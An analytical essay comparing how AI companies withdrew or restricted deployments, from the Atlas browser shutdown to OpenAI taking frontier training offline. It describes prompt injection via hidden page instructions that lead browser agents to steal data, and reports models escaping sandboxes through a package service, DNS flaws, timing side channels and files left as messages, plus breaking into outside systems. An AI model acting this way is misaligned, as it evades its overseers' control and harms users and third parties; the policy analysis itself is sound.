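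Capability thresholds of this kind are common. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found them in the policies of nine companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The thresholds suit browser agents poorly because they are based on what a model can do, while much of an agent's danger comes from the accounts it can reach. A company could comply with its thresholds and still sell an agent that a web page can hijack.

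OpenAI's second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers its legal duties, including those under the EU's AI Act. It relies partly on the amount of computing power used to train a model, which again describes the model and not the product. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would revise the older framework to cover training as well as deployment and to take more account of the environments in which models operate. The second change could allow a rule about logged-in browsers. But the most concrete proposal since then, in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, would require structured safety documentation before a company continues a frontier training run.

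The four cases below differ in what the company took away and why.

| Case | What ended or was limited | Who decided, and why | What remained | Is the risk known to have fallen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, August 2026 | One browser | OpenAI, to combine its products | Browser agents in other OpenAI products | No |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | Some cybersecurity and biology help for the public | Anthropic, to prevent misuse | The same model with fewer safeguards for approved organisations | No public measurement |
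| Grok, January 2026 | Edits that put real people in revealing clothing | xAI, after a public scandal | Chat and other image features | Only in part |
| OpenAI's frontier training, autumn 2026 | Live internet access | OpenAI, after its models broke out | Training on stored web pages | Probably, though OpenAI expects new weaknesses |

### The end of ChatGPT Atlas

OpenAI launched its Atlas browser for the Mac on 21 October 2025. Anyone could use it, but its agent was available only to paying customers, as a preview. OpenAI suggested giving the agent a recipe and having it find a grocery shop, fill a cart and order the ingredients.

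OpenAI wrote in *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) that the agent could not run code in the browser, download files, install extensions or open other programs on the computer. It also warned that hidden instructions in a page or an email could make the agent steal data from sites where the user was logged in, and that "our safeguards will not stop every attack". Researchers later demonstrated such a theft on their own test pages.

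On 9 July 2026 OpenAI announced that its Atlas browser would stop working on 9 August. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* told users that the agent features were moving into ChatGPT and Codex, where the company would build on what it had learned. In *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*, Stan (2026) attributed the decision to OpenAI's merger of ChatGPT, Codex and Atlas into one desktop app, and linked it to a wider effort to cut side projects and compete with Anthropic.

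This was not a security withdrawal. OpenAI's notice mentioned security only to explain why people should not keep using a browser that would get no more updates. The product ended, but the deployment mode went on in several forms:

- The ChatGPT desktop app has a built-in browser that can log in to accounts and download files.
- A remote browser on OpenAI's servers lets agents work away from the user's computer.
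- An extension puts ChatGPT in the user's own Chrome.

Hall reports in *OpenAI explains what will happen when ChatGPT Atlas shuts down this weekend* that the desktop app can also control Safari if the user allows it. OpenAI recommends the Chrome extension for tasks that need an existing signed-in session, where a hijacked agent can do the most damage.

Switching from Atlas could have raised or lowered an individual user's risk. People who switched to the built-in browser had to sign in to their websites again, so they may have connected fewer accounts than they had in Atlas. People who switched to the Chrome extension gave the agent access to their everyday browser. The new products are also advertised as letting the agent download files, which Atlas did not allow at launch. There seem to be no figures on how many people chose each option, or on successful attacks before and after the switch.

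The move may matter for a future withdrawal because Google had no control over Atlas but could block OpenAI's Chrome extension through its store.

### A month's notice

Atlas lasted 292 days, and its users had 31 days to leave. Google removed NPAPI plug-ins from Chrome two years after announcing that it would. Oracle deleted the applet classes from Java a decade after that.

OpenAI could move faster because hardly anyone outside the company had to rebuild anything. Websites had to replace their applets, but Atlas opened ordinary web pages, which didn't need to change. OpenAI also had substitutes ready, whereas Google had to wait for websites to find their own.

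Users still had to export bookmarks and save important pages themselves, and administrators had to tell their colleagues and update their instructions. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement*, anyone who missed the deadline could ask for help, but the company did not guarantee that it could recover the data.

A month was enough for a young product with close substitutes from the same company. It would be less adequate for a business that relied on logged-in agents for its daily work and could not switch to another one. But the Atlas case suggests that websites, which slowed the withdrawal of applets for years, would not be much of an obstacle to withdrawing browser agents.

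### One model for two groups of users

Anthropic offers one model under two names, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations can apply for Mythos if they want to use the model for beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research. Gangwar (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, describes Mythos as the version without Fable's safeguards.

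Anthropic first judged its Mythos model so disruptive that no existing safeguards were sufficient, and gave it to only a handful of organisations. Less than three months later, on 9 June 2026, it released Fable 5 to the public, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported, but held back the part it considered most dangerous. This was not a withdrawal in the strict sense, since the public never had the unrestricted version.

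Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* explains that when someone asked Fable 5 about a restricted subject, the safeguards could block the request and send it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, which suggests that most users lost little. It also said its tests had found no universal jailbreak, meaning a single trick that defeats the safeguards on every subject. Neither result shows how many attacks or dangerous experiments the safeguards prevented, and both describe Fable 5, not the November version.

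Anthropic also withdrew both models completely for a time, which went much further than ending one deployment mode. In a notice attached to its June announcement, Anthropic said it was suspending access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and it said in a later notice that they were available again. Gangwar attributes the suspension to government directives.

The split between Fable and Mythos is a good model for restricting people who might do harm on purpose. It would help less against prompt injection, where the user is honest and the attacker wrote the web page. Anthropic learns nothing about the pages a customer's agent will read by checking the customer's identity. A similar application process could still help decide which companies may run logged-in agents, if it examined their security as well as their intentions.

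### Grok's image editing

In January 2026 xAI restricted a feature of its chatbot Grok that people were using to undress others in photographs. Users of the social network X had been posting requests under pictures of women, and in some cases children, and Grok had replied with the altered images. Regulators in several countries began to investigate, and Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok.

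X first limited Grok's image features in those public replies to paying subscribers. In the middle of the month, it announced that the Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis, even for subscribers. Chat and other kinds of image editing remained available.

The restriction probably reduced the most visible abuse, but journalists who tested Grok afterwards could still obtain sexualised images of real people, in some cases through Grok's separate app. The model could still make the images, so blocking them in one place left other places open. A company that withdrew a browser agent but still let its model control the same browser through a desktop app would have this problem too.

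### Live internet access in OpenAI's training

OpenAI's decision to train its most advanced models without live internet access is the closest of the four cases to the withdrawal of applets, because the company stopped running its models in one dangerous way, for security reasons, but kept developing and selling them.

It began in July 2026 with a test of the models' hacking ability. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the models got around the controls meant to keep them offline. They used an internal service for fetching software components to reach the internet, and left files there as messages for one another. They then broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

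In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI says it immediately paused its advanced models in research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each kind of work separately before letting it resume. It also paused some training for two weeks and expanded its monitoring, which used about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored.

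These repairs did not hold. On 20 September, an agent working on a search task found a fault in the system that translates internet names into addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring noticed within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the run. It then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. (A Reuters report, KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, dates the incident to 2 September, but the other accounts give the 20th.)

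OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out the resulting policy. OpenAI now trains frontier models offline, behind three layers of isolation. It has also built a central control system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The system acts where the models run, so it works even if a researcher has not added an off switch. Output also stops if the control system fails.

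The ban applies only while a model is in research. Once the model has passed a safety review, OpenAI's staff can use it with access to the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI calls this step a large change in risk. Kitson (2026) points out in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* that the isolation is incomplete even in research, because some monitoring and testing still needs outside connections. The ban is supposed to last until OpenAI has developed stronger security.

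There is some evidence that the risk has fallen. OpenAI told its strongest models to try to break out of their sandboxes, and they processed hundreds of billions of tokens (small units of text) in the attempt. Some escaped through software bugs, and others passed messages between isolated machines by manipulating the timing of the hardware. OpenAI fixed the flaws it found and contributed patches to open-source projects, including Linux. It says its monitoring now catches every attempt, but it expects more powerful models to find new weaknesses. In October, outside evaluators from METR and Redwood Research also reported several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems.

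This leaves OpenAI in a weaker position than Google was in with applets. Applets could not run in Chrome 45, but OpenAI's models still run on machines connected to other machines, so the ban works only while the barriers between those machines hold. It is more like the applet sandbox than the removal of NPAPI, although the people maintaining the ban can watch every run and stop them all.

### Why no browser agent has gone the same way

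No vendor appears to have withdrawn a browser agent because it was insecure. OpenAI closed Atlas, but for other reasons. Vendors have patched their agents, blocked some sites and added permissions.

OpenAI has thus been stricter with its own training runs than with its customers' browsers. It says researchers cannot yet rely on a model's good behaviour alone to prevent harm during training, so it isolates and monitors those runs. For released products, it relies more on filters, the model's behaviour and investigations after the fact.

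The company gives three reasons for treating research more strictly. Models in training have not completed their safety training and reviews. Research can involve much larger groups of agents, such as the 10,000 that OpenAI set to work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. And training involves huge numbers of actions that no person looks at individually.

These are good reasons to worry more about a model in training that breaks out on its own. They are less convincing for prompt injection, because a released agent, unlike a model in training, reads pages written by strangers while logged in to a real person's accounts.

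The cases also differ in who bears the losses. When OpenAI took its training offline, it accepted delays to its own research to prevent incidents it would have had to answer for. If it withdrew logged-in agents, it would lose customers, while users bear much of the loss from a hijacked agent. O'Brien and colleagues foresaw this problem in 2023 and suggested that regulators, industry standards or financial incentives might be needed to make withdrawal worthwhile.
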